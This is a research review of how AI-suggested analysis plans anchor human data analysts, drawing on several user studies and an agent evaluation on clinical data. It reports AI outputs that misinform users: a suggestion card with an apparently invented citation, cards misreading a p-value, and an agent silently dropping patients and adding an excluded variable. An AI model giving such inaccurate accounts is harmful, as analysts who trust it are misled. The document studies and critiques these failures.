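# How AI-suggested analysis plans influence human data analysts: evidence from user studies

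## What it means to be anchored on a suggested analysis plan, and how to measure it

An analysis plan sets out how to answer a question from a dataset, including the choice of variables, exclusions, statistical model and test. Analysts have long based these choices on training, habit and advice from colleagues. Since about 2023, they have also been able to get suggestions from assistants such as ChatGPT, which are built on large language models. An assistant might suggest controlling for age, dropping extreme values or switching to a different type of regression. Some newer systems, called data-analysis agents, plan, run and revise a whole multi-step analysis with little prompting.

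Studies of how AI-suggested analysis plans affect analysts have measured several different things under similar names. An analyst can accept a suggestion she would have followed anyway, so the assistant doesn't change her choice. She can follow a wrong suggestion, which is overreliance. Or a suggestion, good or bad, can move her away from the choice she would have made alone, which is anchoring.

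### Why the plan matters: one dataset, 29 analyses

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how much depends on the analysis plan. In this crowdsourced experiment, 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows described one player-referee pair, with the number of matches they had shared and the cards the player had received. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

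The teams reported their results as odds ratios, or the organisers converted them. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 29 estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, and the median was 1.31, which means 31 percent higher odds of a red card at the dark end of the scale than at the light end. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect.

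These numbers came from very different analysis plans. Most teams used logistic regression, which models the chance of a yes-or-no event. Others used Poisson models, which are designed for counts, or ordinary linear models.

| Model family | Teams | Teams with a significant effect | Median odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 15 | 11 | 1.34 |
| Poisson | 6 | 4 | 1.36 |
| Linear | 6 | 3 | 1.21 |
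| Other | 2 | 2 | 1.71 and 2.88 (single estimates) |

The choice of covariates, the variables that an analysis holds constant, varied even more. All teams accounted for the number of games, but they used 21 different combinations of other covariates. The player's position was the only one of these that appeared in more than half of the analyses (69 percent), and three teams used none.

The full range somewhat overstates the disagreement. The two largest estimates were very imprecise (the 95 percent interval around 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. Still, a reader shown one of these analyses at random would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing one that found no significant effect.

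Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that the quality of the analysts explained the spread in estimates. Among the nine teams with the most statistical experience, 78 percent reported a significant effect, compared with 68 percent of the other teams, and the estimates varied about equally in both groups. Plans that other teams had rated highly produced a median estimate of 1.31, and plans with lower ratings produced 1.28. Team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their teams' results. The teams had also commented on one another's methods before the final round, so the spread remained even after a good deal of human advice.

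A dispute over control variables shows how a single choice can matter. Ten teams had controlled for the player's club or league. After a preliminary reanalysis, the leader of another team suspected that these variables might account for some of the non-significant results. The data recorded only each player's club at the time of collection, although many players had changed clubs during the careers it covered. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without the variables and let each team decide which version to keep. Some of the remaining spread in results probably comes from the wording of the question. It can be read literally, as being about a plain difference between two groups, which needs no controls, or as being about discrimination, which requires comparing players who are alike in position and style of play.

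When several analysis plans are defensible, an assistant that gives everyone the same advice could narrow the range of published results without making any of them more accurate. Analysts who thought they had reached their conclusions independently would then agree partly because they had received the same advice.

### Planning suggestions and execution assistance

Language models do much for analysts besides suggesting plans. *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2024), a study in which analysts worked on the same football data, distinguishes planning from execution. Execution assistance helps an analyst carry out a choice she has already made. For example, if she wants a logistic regression with position as a covariate, the assistant supplies the code. A planning suggestion is advice on the choice itself, such as also controlling for the player's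 age because age may affect how a player behaves on the field.

Analysts may welcome planning suggestions while deciding what to do next. Gu and colleagues point to a second occasion, when an analyst is busy with code and unaware of a plausible alternative. Advice is most useful then, but it also comes before the analyst has thought about the alternative independently.

The distinction between execution and planning assistance matters for measurement because execution assistance can be judged against what the analyst intended. If she asked for a logistic regression and the code fits a linear one, the code is wrong. A planning suggestion cannot be judged this way because it changes what she intends. The two kinds of assistance also overlap in practice. When a code assistant completes a regression formula, it fills in covariates, so an analyst who accepts the line for its syntax also accepts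 part of a plan.

### Definitions and formulas

Each measure below needs a different record of what happened.

| Measure | Formula | What the study must know |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | usable suggestions that end up in the work ÷ usable suggestions offered | the final analysis |
| Overreliance rate | wrong suggestions followed ÷ wrong suggestions offered | which suggestions were wrong |
| Underreliance rate | correct suggestions rejected ÷ correct suggestions offered | which suggestions were correct |
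| Anchoring (in a group) | share choosing the option with the suggestion − share choosing it without | what comparable people choose unaided |
| Weight of advice | (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) | each person's unaided first answer |

The two reliance rates quantify the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance in research on AI-assisted decisions. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, describe over-reliance as blindly accepting a model's recommendations even when it makes sizable mistakes, and under-reliance as avoiding its recommendations even when they are highly accurate. Both terms describe behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind, and note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce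 their workload or explore its capabilities. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a count of what analysts did.

Suppose 100 analysts work on a dataset without help and 30 choose a Poisson model. Another 100 comparable analysts get the same data with a suggestion to use a Poisson model, and 50 do so. The acceptance rate is 50 percent, and the anchoring effect is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points. If the suggestion discouraged nobody from using the Poisson model, 30 of the 50 who accepted it would have chosen that model anyway, and the assistant changed the choices of the other 20.

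Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the shift is about 13 points either way. With ten people in each group and the same percentages, it would be about 42 points, twice the size of the shift.

To illustrate anchoring on a number, suppose an analyst plans to drop as outliers all values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. The assistant recommends a cutoff of 2, and she settles on 2.25. Her weight of advice is (2.25 − 3) ÷ (2 − 3) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way from her first answer to the advice. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it in full. It would be below 0 if she moved away from the advice and above 1 if she overshot it. The measure is undefined when her first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero.

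How far an analyst has moved depends on the scale. An analyst who goes from a cutoff of 3 to 2.25 has moved three quarters of the way to 2. In normally distributed data, a cutoff of 3 removes about 27 of every 10,000 values, a cutoff of 2.25 about 244 and a cutoff of 2 about 455. Measured by rows dropped, the same analyst has moved (244 − 27) ÷ (455 − 27), or about half of the way. Both answers are valid, but researchers have to choose the scale before they look at the data.

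The weight of advice measure comes from psychological research that predates language models. In a "judge–advisor system", one person, the judge, hears a recommendation from another before making a final decision. In their review of that research, Lu and colleagues report that judges usually give good advice more weight than bad, but heavily discount advice that is far from their own opinion. The distance between the suggestion and the analyst's first answer is therefore likely to affect the result, and a study in which the assistant proposes only small changes may find analysts more willing to follow it than a study with bolder proposals.

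### Why a high acceptance rate is not enough

The football data provide a rough baseline because the 29 teams chose their covariates without an assistant. Twenty of them controlled for the player's position. If an assistant had suggested that covariate to 29 similar teams and 20 had used it, the acceptance rate would have been 69 percent, but the measured shift would have been zero. Only one team controlled for the number of cards the referee had awarded. If an assistant had suggested that covariate and a fifth of analysts had used it, the acceptance rate would have looked low, but most of those who accepted would not otherwise have used it.

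The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether analysts judged the suggestions correctly. An analyst who accepts nine suggestions out of ten may have rejected the only bad one, or may have read none of them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know the quality of each suggestion in advance, and they often plant the faulty ones themselves.

Measuring anchoring requires an estimate of what the analyst would have done without the suggestion, which nobody can observe once she has seen it. One solution is to record her unaided answer first, then show her the suggestion and record her final choice. This gives a measure for every person. But someone who has just written down a cutoff may defend it, which would make the assistant's influence look weaker than in ordinary use, where the suggestion often arrives before the analyst has settled on anything. People also change their minds on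 a second look without any advice, so a careful study includes a group that answers twice unaided.

Alternatively, a study can randomly assign some analysts to work without the suggestion and compare the two groups. This keeps working conditions closer to normal, but it gives only an average effect and doesn't identify which analysts the suggestion influenced. In the invented Poisson example, the net shift of 20 could mean that 20 people moved towards the suggestion and none moved away, but it could equally mean that 50 moved towards it and 30 moved away.

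The football teams are only a loose control group. They worked over many months, received comments from their peers, and were not randomly assigned to work without an assistant.

### Reliance depends on how good the assistant is

An overreliance rate can mislead when the assistant is usually right. Suppose the assistant is correct in 90 of 100 cases, the analyst would be correct in 60 on her own, and she has no way to tell the good suggestions from the bad. Her best policy is to follow every suggestion. She will be right in 90 cases, but her overreliance rate will be 100 percent because she will have followed all ten wrong suggestions.

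*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this kind of contradiction in published experiments. People with an AI recommendation often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more often. But most of their losses come from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as overreliance.

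Their alternative starts from cases of disagreement. The reliance level is the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the person's own prior answer:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI recommendation, given that AI recommendation ≠ own answer)

The reliance level excludes analysts who would have chosen the suggested model anyway, because in their case following the AI and following their own judgment look the same. In the invented Poisson example, 70 of 100 analysts would have chosen another model. If the suggestion put nobody off the Poisson model, 20 of those 70 followed it, a reliance level of 29 percent. With only a control group, researchers can't tell whether it put anyone off, so the true level could be as high as 50 of 70, or 71 percent. Asking each analyst for an unaided first answer would show how many switched.

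Guo and colleagues compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall from the ideal score into two parts. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, R₀ the score from always following either the AI or the human, whichever is better on average, and B the person's actual score. Let Rₘ be the best score possible at the person's own reliance level.

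- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom.
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following it in the wrong cases.

Telling analysts how accurate the assistant is overall may correct the first loss, but correcting the second requires helping them judge the individual case.

All of this assumes there is a correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language model output can be partly correct or a matter of judgement, and the 21 covariate sets in the football study show how often this is true of analysis plans. A mistyped formula is clearly an error, but analysts can reasonably disagree about whether to control for the player's club. For choices like this, a study can measure anchoring but has no firm basis for calculating a rate of overreliance.

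### Which parts of an analysis agents handle well

The quality of the assistance also varies within a single analysis. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, September 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues tested an agent stage by stage, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and public data on 7,802 eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The reference was an earlier published analysis of the same data.

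The agent worked in three modes with different degrees of autonomy and on three kinds of task: proposing research questions, writing and carrying out an analysis plan based on a general aim, and carrying out a plan that the investigators had written. It ran each combination of mode and task three times, for 27 runs in total. The analyses used Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate how long patients take to reach an outcome, and Cox models, which estimate how much a factor speeds up or delays that outcome.

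| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Research questions | 18 questions, with mean ratings out of 5 of 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing the plan | All 9 plans named the right statistical framework |
| Kaplan–Meier estimates | Nearly identical in all 17 completed runs |
| Selecting patients, agent's own plan | 7 of 9 runs wrongly left out 184 of 5,978 eyes |
| Selecting patients, investigators' plan | 7 of 8 completed runs matched the reference |
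| Cox model, investigators' plan | All 8 completed runs included a variable that the plan excluded, and 4 gave a main estimate clearly off the reference |
| Written summary | 8 of 17 fully satisfactory, 7 with minor issues, 2 with clinically meaningful errors |

An analyst who adopted the agent's choice of framework would have matched the reference all nine times. But if she had then trusted the code because the plan looked sound, she would often have inherited a mistake. The 184 eyes were missing because the code used a strict inequality where the reference used a non-strict one, and it ran without warning. Two of the most detailed plans led to some of the worst code. One script crashed, and another included a variable that its own plan had ruled out, which lowered the main hazard ratio (the Cox model's measure of effect) from 1.434 to 1.329. The least specific plan led to the correct selection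 of patients. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the selection error, because all six runs in the two less autonomous modes repeated it exactly.

None of the original runs tested whether the data met the assumptions of the Cox model. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it could do the checks but had left them out of its plan. These results come from one AI model and one dataset that others had already cleaned. The AI model could also retrieve the published findings when asked about them, which may have helped it choose the right framework.

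The reference analysis is also flawed. Several important variables in the published Cox models violated the proportional-hazards assumption, which requires a factor's relative effect to stay constant over time, and the original code did not account for patients who contributed both eyes. A run that matches the reference estimate could therefore be repeating a flawed analysis.

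## How often analysts adopted planning suggestions: the 2024 Wizard-of-Oz study

Gu and colleagues gave 13 trained analysts planning suggestions and recorded which ones they used. The analysts adopted 47 (51.6 percent) of the 91 suggestions that they could have built into their analyses.

The assistants available at the time, such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, mostly completed code or answered questions. None offered unprompted advice on how to plan an analysis. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic.

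### The analysts, the task and the hidden operator

Sixty people volunteered through university mailing lists. From these, Gu and colleagues invited people who rated their own programming and statistics skills at 4 or 5 out of 5 and were familiar with computational notebooks, which combine code, results and notes in one document. Of the 13 who took part, five were doctoral students and four were master's students. The others were a professor, a research scientist, a postdoctoral researcher and a data scientist. Seven of the 13 had never used an AI code assistant.

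Each analyst spent about 75 minutes on the football question that the 29 teams had worked on, with a smaller sample of the data and the ten variables those teams had used most. The researchers asked the analysts to imagine that they were leading a research team and that a league would use their results to decide whether to pay for bias training. They told the analysts to have reasons for their choices and to make sure the results held up under other assumptions, but did not require them to finish. Afterwards, in an interview of about half an hour, the analysts reviewed every suggestion and rated it helpful, neutral or unhelpful.

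The suggestions appeared as cards in a side panel of JupyterLab, a widely used notebook program. Analysts did not have to ask for them. Clicking a card scrolled the notebook to the relevant passage, and a button copied any code on the card.

One of the researchers, the "wizard", watched the analyst's screen and listened over Zoom from another room. The wizard had 32 suggestions ready in a spreadsheet and wrote others on the spot with ChatGPT, sometimes correcting the output by hand. The wizard favoured planning advice and gave coding help mainly when an analyst was stuck or had asked for it in a notebook comment. If an analyst ignored many suggestions of one kind, the wizard offered that kind less often.

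Gu and colleagues derived eight categories of suggestions from 15 publications about how people analyse data and from the points where the 29 teams analysing the football data had differed.

| Category | Example | Counted in the 51.6 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain background | Earlier research on race and refereeing | No |
| Data wrangling | Check for missing values | Yes |
| Conceptual model | Control for age, because impulsivity declines with age | Yes |
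| Operationalizing constructs | Average the two raters' skin-tone scores | Yes |
| Choice of statistical model | Use a Poisson model, because red cards are counts | Yes |
| High-level planning | Consider including covariates | Yes |
| Interpretation of results | What a regression output means | No |
| Execution assistance | Code for a correlation | No |

One of the longer suggestions was to create a variable for a player's "star status", on the theory that referees may go easier on famous players. It measured fame by goals per game, with a caveat that this would miss star defenders, and included code for the calculation.

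Most of the planning suggestions came with code, which makes it hard to know why an analyst adopted one. A doctoral student in civil engineering liked the suggestion to add body mass index partly because he didn't know the formula by heart and it saved him a search. He may have added the variable because he was persuaded that a player's build matters, or because the code made it so easy.

### What the denominator leaves out

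The analysts saw an average of 11.85 suggestions each, including 9.85 planning suggestions. That is about one suggestion every six minutes. Across all 13 analysts, the averages imply a total of 154 suggestions, 128 for planning and 26 for execution assistance.

The acceptance rate covers only 91 of the 128 planning suggestions. Gu and colleagues excluded the other 37 because they gave background on the subject or interpreted results, which an analyst could not reasonably incorporate into a notebook. Including them would lower the rate to 37 percent (47 of 128), but it would also count background information as rejected suggestions.

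Excluding background and interpretation makes sense for counting adoptions, but both can still influence an analyst in ways that the 47 would not include. She may look harder for racial bias after reading on a card that earlier studies found it, or stop looking for a better model after reading that a result is significant.

The excluded categories also contain the clearest errors among the sample suggestions that Gu and colleagues print. One card interprets a test with a p-value of 0.0523, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the groups did not really differ. It wrongly states that the analyst can reject the hypothesis of no difference at the 0.05 level, which requires a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Another card counts a regression's intercept, which is a constant, as a predictor variable. Six of the 13 analysts liked the cards that interpreted results, but the professor found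 them useless because they told him what he already knew.

A background card cites a 2010 study of English football by Price and Wolfers, titled "Racial Bias in the Allocation of Fouls in Soccer". The reference appears to be invented. The two economists' 2010 paper is about basketball and first appeared as a working paper, *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2007). They found that referees called more personal fouls against players of a different race from the refereeing crew.

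Analysts read and rejected some of the 44 suggestions they did not adopt, but two analysts missed some altogether, partly because the panel had become cluttered. Suggestions also went unnoticed in *ProactiveVA* (2025), where ten postgraduate students explored event data for 15 minutes with a working language-model agent. The agent made an average of 13.5 suggestions per student, and 8.5 of these (63 percent) went ahead. The students often hadn't noticed the others.

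The count of adopted suggestions is also somewhat imprecise. One researcher watched the recordings and logged whether each suggestion had entered the working analysis. That is straightforward for a suggested age variable, but less so for a card advising the analyst to consider covariates, since most people analysing these data would include some anyway.

### What made analysts take up a suggestion

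Eight of the 13 analysts liked suggestions that matched their own ideas or plans. The postdoctoral researcher said of the card about age that the assistant "actually somehow knew that I was going to do this". A master's student was pleased that the assistant gave the same conclusion she had just typed. Suggestions like these save work and give reassurance, but they don't change the plan.

The study's set-up may have produced some of the matches. The researchers encouraged the analysts to think aloud, and the operator could hear them. An analyst who mentioned that he might look at age could have received a card about age. An assistant that only reads the notebook would have fewer chances to suggest something the analyst already had in mind.

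Nearly all the analysts (12 of 13) also said that planning suggestions often gave them ideas they had not considered. A doctoral student in public policy had not realised that the skin-tone rating combined the scores of two raters. A master's student in data science took up the suggestion to calculate age from the birthday column, which had confirmed another analyst's plan. He said, "Without the suggestion, I wouldn't have thought of it", although he added that he might have read about it and included it much later.

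Nine of the 13 analysts felt that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at a different moment. One did not finish reading a card because, she said, "I was trying to complete what I already started". Another ignored a suggestion because he was still working on his variables. Five analysts were open to advice that departed only slightly from what they were doing. A planning suggestion takes more effort to consider than a piece of code, because the analyst has to weigh the reasons for it and work out how it fits with the rest of the plan.

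Later evidence on timing comes from software developers. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professionals for five days as they used an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions made at natural breaks in the work, such as just after committing a code change, and dismissed 62 percent of those made in the middle of a task. Timing may not account for the whole difference, because one trigger for mid-task suggestions was the developer's rejection of an earlier AI edit, and someone who has just turned down one suggestion may not want another. Engaging with a suggestion also does not necessarily mean adopting it.

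Developers in that study took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues think this is because the suggestions fitted the developers' thinking better, but the developers could also have examined them less closely. Good moments to offer suggestions may be harder to find in data analysis, because analysts move back and forth between writing code, reading output and reconsidering earlier choices, and have no equivalent of a commit to mark the end of a step.

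Analysts' statistical background affected whether they adopted suggestions. Five analysts found some of the suggestions too basic. Six received suggestions they didn't know enough statistics to follow, even though everyone in the study had rated their own skills highly. Three of these six ignored the unfamiliar suggestions, two spent time on them and remained confused, and one thought of looking them up online.

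Explanations helped several people understand what a card was for. The public policy student particularly liked being told why age might matter. But long explanations discouraged some participants. A doctoral student in computational finance skipped cards with too much text.

### Convincing advice that an analyst could not judge

A doctoral student in atmospheric sciences, who had rated her statistical experience at 5 out of 5, found one suggestion "very convincing". But she said she didn't know whether the assistant was leading her astray, because her knowledge of statistics was no longer fresh enough to judge the approach.

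The same student said that the assistant had turned her into a "clicking machine" instead of an analytical thinker. She called autopilot "a welcome path" that she could choose. She said it appealed to her because she had less to think about, and that the quality and quantity of the help made it easy to stop thinking critically.

Her other remarks suggest that she didn't believe everything the assistant told her. She was suspicious of a card that summarised outside studies because she couldn't see where the information came from, which was reasonable given the football reference above. She also spent part of the session writing notes in the notebook to see how the assistant would respond. It seems she could be sceptical about sources and still accept a well-argued statistical suggestion, perhaps because a doubtful source is easier to recognise than a doubtful model.

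Gu and colleagues observed more generally that some analysts relied too much on the suggestions and often did not take the time to assess them. Others were careful, including a doctoral student in political science who distrusted a suggested variable and checked its code line by line. Two of the most striking remarks come from one person. They show how an experienced analyst can end up following advice without checking it, but the published results give no count of how many analysts relied too much on the suggestions and how many were careful.

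The acceptance rate cannot fill that gap either, because Gu and colleagues tried to give good suggestions and did not deliberately include wrong ones.

### How far the 51.6 percent can be trusted

The figure is an imprecise estimate of how willing analysts are to take advice. If the 91 decisions had been independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 41 to 62 percent. But 13 people made them, about seven each, and a person who likes one suggestion will probably be more inclined to like the next, so the real uncertainty is larger. The number of suggestions also varied considerably between analysts, and those who received more have more weight in the total.

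The operator's habit of holding back unpopular kinds of advice raises the adoption rate. Suppose an analyst adopts 60 percent of suggestions about coding variables and 20 percent of suggestions about new covariates. If she sees five of each, she will adopt 40 percent of them on average. If the operator notices her preference and shows her eight of the first kind and two of the second, she will adopt 52 percent on average, although she is no more willing to take either kind of advice than before.

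Companies that run assistants at scale face the same problem. *AI-Assisted SQL Authoring at Industry Scale* (2024) covers a tool that completes database queries for employees at Meta. In the first quarter of 2024, employees accepted 21 percent of the suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds. The tool's developers warn that the acceptance rate is easy to game and prefer to count the characters accepted per opportunity. An opportunity is any edit that could have triggered a suggestion, so showing fewer suggestions does not improve the score. A rough equivalent for the football study is the number of adoptions per analyst, which was 3.6 in 75 minutes.

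Meta's 21 percent and the analysts' 51.6 percent are not comparable as measures of trust. Query completions appear while someone is typing and take almost no effort to ignore, whereas a researcher chose each side-panel card for a particular analyst at a particular moment.

Several other features of the study probably raised the rate. The volunteers were willing to work with an AI assistant, the assistant was a novelty, and no real policy depended on the results. Gu and colleagues acknowledge all three. The instruction to consider other assumptions may also have made people more receptive to alternatives. Other features may have lowered the rate. The hidden human was slightly slower than software would have been, some cards arrived at bad moments, and analysts with only 75 minutes may have skipped advice they would have followed if they had a week. The published data are not enough to determine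 the net effect.

The study's largest limitation is that it had no comparable group working without suggestions, so it cannot measure anchoring. The 29 teams that analyzed the football data are not comparable enough to serve as that group.

*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) included a comparison group, which the football study lacked. The researchers asked 51 data scientists to build a model for approving or denying loans. Some saw notices about possible fairness problems throughout the work, some saw them only at the end, and some never saw them. The notices came from software that tracked each participant's code and data, not from a language model.

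Participants who saw the notices throughout were far less likely than those without them to use protected characteristics such as race as predictors. They were also more likely to fill in missing values instead of dropping the affected rows. Participants without notices did not calculate the key information themselves. Harrison and colleagues' results make it plausible that unrequested messages in a notebook can change an analysis, but they don't show how many of the 47 adoptions in the football study were changes of that kind.

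Even without a control group, the football study could have provided some evidence of anchoring. Five analysts wrote out their steps in detail, and one of them spent her first 20 minutes planning on paper. Comparing such plans with the finished notebooks would have shown where the analysts departed from them, and the recordings might have shown whether a card appeared before each departure. Gu and colleagues do not report making this comparison.

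### Did the suggestions widen the options?

Gu and colleagues give a different reason for planning assistance, which is that analysts often overlook reasonable alternatives that an assistant can point out. The researchers connect this with multiverse analysis, in which researchers run all the reasonable combinations of choices and report how much the result varies. On this view, a suggestion is useful even if the analyst considers and rejects it, because she now knows that her result depends on a choice. One participant similarly said that she did not take all the suggestions but saw things that she might need to look at.

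The interviews support the first step of this argument. Twelve of 13 experienced analysts said they encountered new ideas, and some could name them, so the suggestions evidently did more than repeat the analysts' own plans. Learning that two raters had scored skin tone improves an analysis by almost any standard, because an analyst who misses this may misread her main variable.

The evidence that suggestions make analyses more robust is much weaker. An analyst who adds age after never having considered it widens her analysis only if she compares the results with and without it. Otherwise, she has just replaced one model with another. Gu and colleagues do not report how many people made that comparison, and they say that they studied preferences and did not evaluate the quality of the analyses.

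The operator also gave the same or very similar cards to different participants, which may have made their analyses more alike. To find out, the researchers would have had to check whether the 13 analyses varied less than those of similar analysts who had no assistant.

### Seven design guidelines

Gu and colleagues end with seven recommendations for people who build analysis assistants. They based the recommendations on what the participants said and did, but did not test them.

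1. **Agree on goals.** Analysts often wanted speed, while the assistant's purpose was a more careful analysis. The assistant should state its aims at the start and keep checking them against the analyst's.
2. **Suit the analyst's background.** A short conversation on first use could establish what she knows, and she could ask for further explanation or a simpler alternative.
3. **Match the level of advice she wants.** This can range from a single parameter to a whole plan, perhaps with separate modes for carrying out a step, thinking about it, reflecting on missed steps and exploring.
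4. **Wait until she is open to alternatives.** A "remind me later" button would let her postpone a suggestion without losing it.
5. **Offer several ways to ask.** A keyboard shortcut might request help with one line of code, while a side panel could take broader questions about selected parts of the notebook.
6. **Encourage critical thinking.** The assistant could show how a suggestion would affect the rest of the analysis, or make blind acceptance less convenient.
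7. **Explain suggestions in more than one way.** Analysts could choose between text, code comments and visualizations, and a model could also criticise its own advice.

Some of these conflict. An assistant that adapts to an analyst's background and preferred level of advice will be more pleasant to use, but it may stop showing her the alternatives she tends to ignore. The hidden operator had already adapted in this way. Explanations can also backfire. The atmospheric scientist found a suggestion convincing without being able to tell whether it was right, and a second explanation of the same advice might only have made her more convinced.

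The sixth guideline addresses her problem most directly. Gu and colleagues worry that assistants could become "AI-mediated p-hacking machines", which make it easy to keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result. To slow analysts down, they suggest making them type code by hand, or withholding suggestions until they have sketched their own plan. They caution that too much friction could make people stop using the assistant.

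## Measuring the pull of AI suggestions directly: topic coding and pathology estimates

Unlike the Wizard-of-Oz study, two later experiments recorded what people decided without AI suggestions. In one, analysts labelling school documents matched an AI's labels 55 percent of the time when they worked alone and 73 percent when they could see its suggestions. In the other, pathologists made their own estimate before seeing an AI's, and their answers after seeing it were, on average, about halfway between the two.

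### Labelling school improvement plans

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, studied topic modelling, or finding recurring themes in a set of documents. ("P-20" is American shorthand for education from preschool through graduate school and into work.) The documents were 23 improvement plans in which Missouri school principals set out their main objectives and the data they would use to track progress. Six analysts took part. Akter and colleagues call them experts but do not describe their training.

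The experiment had four conditions:

- **AI only.** A language model did the task alone.
- **Human only.** Analysts worked without AI output.
- **AI and human.** Analysts saw the model's suggestions and could keep, change or delete them.
- **AI and human with a warning.** Analysts saw the same kind of suggestions below a prominent notice about anchoring. It explained the term, told them that earlier research had found the bias in people shown AI suggestions, and asked them "to be extra critical while annotating these documents".

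In the first stage, all six analysts read the same 11 plans and listed the topics they found, with two analysts in each of the three human conditions. They then met and agreed on 13 topics, such as attendance, curriculum and parent engagement. In the second stage, they applied those topics to 12 new plans, each divided into three passages. The design gave each analyst four plans in each human condition and rotated the plans so every plan appeared in all three. The second-stage results cover five of the six analysts, who labelled 180 passages in total.

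The language model had also labelled these passages on its own. For each passage, Akter and colleagues calculated how closely the analyst's topics matched the model's. The match in the human-only condition is the baseline, and any increase above it is an estimate of anchoring.

| Second-stage measure | Human only | AI and human | AI and human, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the AI's topics | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
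| Agreement between paired analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words labelled per minute | 73.8 | 71.2 | 89.9 |

The suggestions raised the overlap by 18.8 percentage points. Unaided analysts differed from the model on 45.4 percent of topic assignments, so the suggestions closed about 41 percent of that gap.

Analysts also agreed more with one another, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Some of this agreement probably came from the suggestions both analysts had seen, so a high kappa here is weaker evidence of reliable coding than researchers often take it to be.

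### How firm the topic-coding result is

Akter and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference in overlap. Each condition had about 60 labelled passages. If the standard deviation of overlap between passages was 30 points, the margin would be about ±11 points. The true margin would be wider, because five people produced all the labels. On these assumptions, an 18.8-point rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

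Another weakness is that every analyst did the unaided plans first, then the plans with suggestions, and the plans with the warning last. By the end they had more practice with the 13 topics, which could have affected their speed and choices.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether the conditions changed how often analysts used each topic, and found no significant difference for any of the 13 topics. They take this as evidence that analysts did not significantly over-rely on the AI. The test can't support that conclusion, because the AI-only condition didn't differ significantly from the human-only condition either, so analysts could have copied every label from the model without producing a significant difference. Comparing frequencies also misses changes in which passages get each label. If an analyst removes "curriculum" from one passage and adds it to another to match the model, her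 overlap with the model rises but her count stays the same.

Other experiments support the main finding more strongly. In an earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labeled interviews about AI policy in India. Their average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and all four experts agreed with the model more when they had suggestions.

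*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main comparison, a label counted as the group's decision if at least three of five people chose it. The group decisions included 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when workers saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they did, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers were not specialists, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the smaller studies as chance.

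The change was large enough to alter a substantive conclusion. Among 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, unaided groups found four in which people based their decisions on data. Groups that saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19. A researcher counting people's reasons for getting vaccinated would have listed this reason among the more common ones instead of treating it as rare.

### Savings in time and cost

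The AI saved a lot of time only when it replaced the analysts. In the first stage, unaided analysts spent an estimated 384 seconds on each plan. Suggestions reduced this by only 1.6 seconds, and suggestions with a warning reduced it by 126 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the AI alone saved 383 seconds.

The cost comparison has the same limit. Akter and colleagues estimate that human topic modelling costs about $48 per document per analyst, while AI processing costs $0.0002 to $0.004 per 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At the top price, 5,000 tokens would cost 20 cents. But the $48 figure comes from research on removing personal details from medical records, and the saving applies only if nobody checks the output. If an analyst reviews the suggestions and the work takes as long as before, the labor cost doesn't fall.

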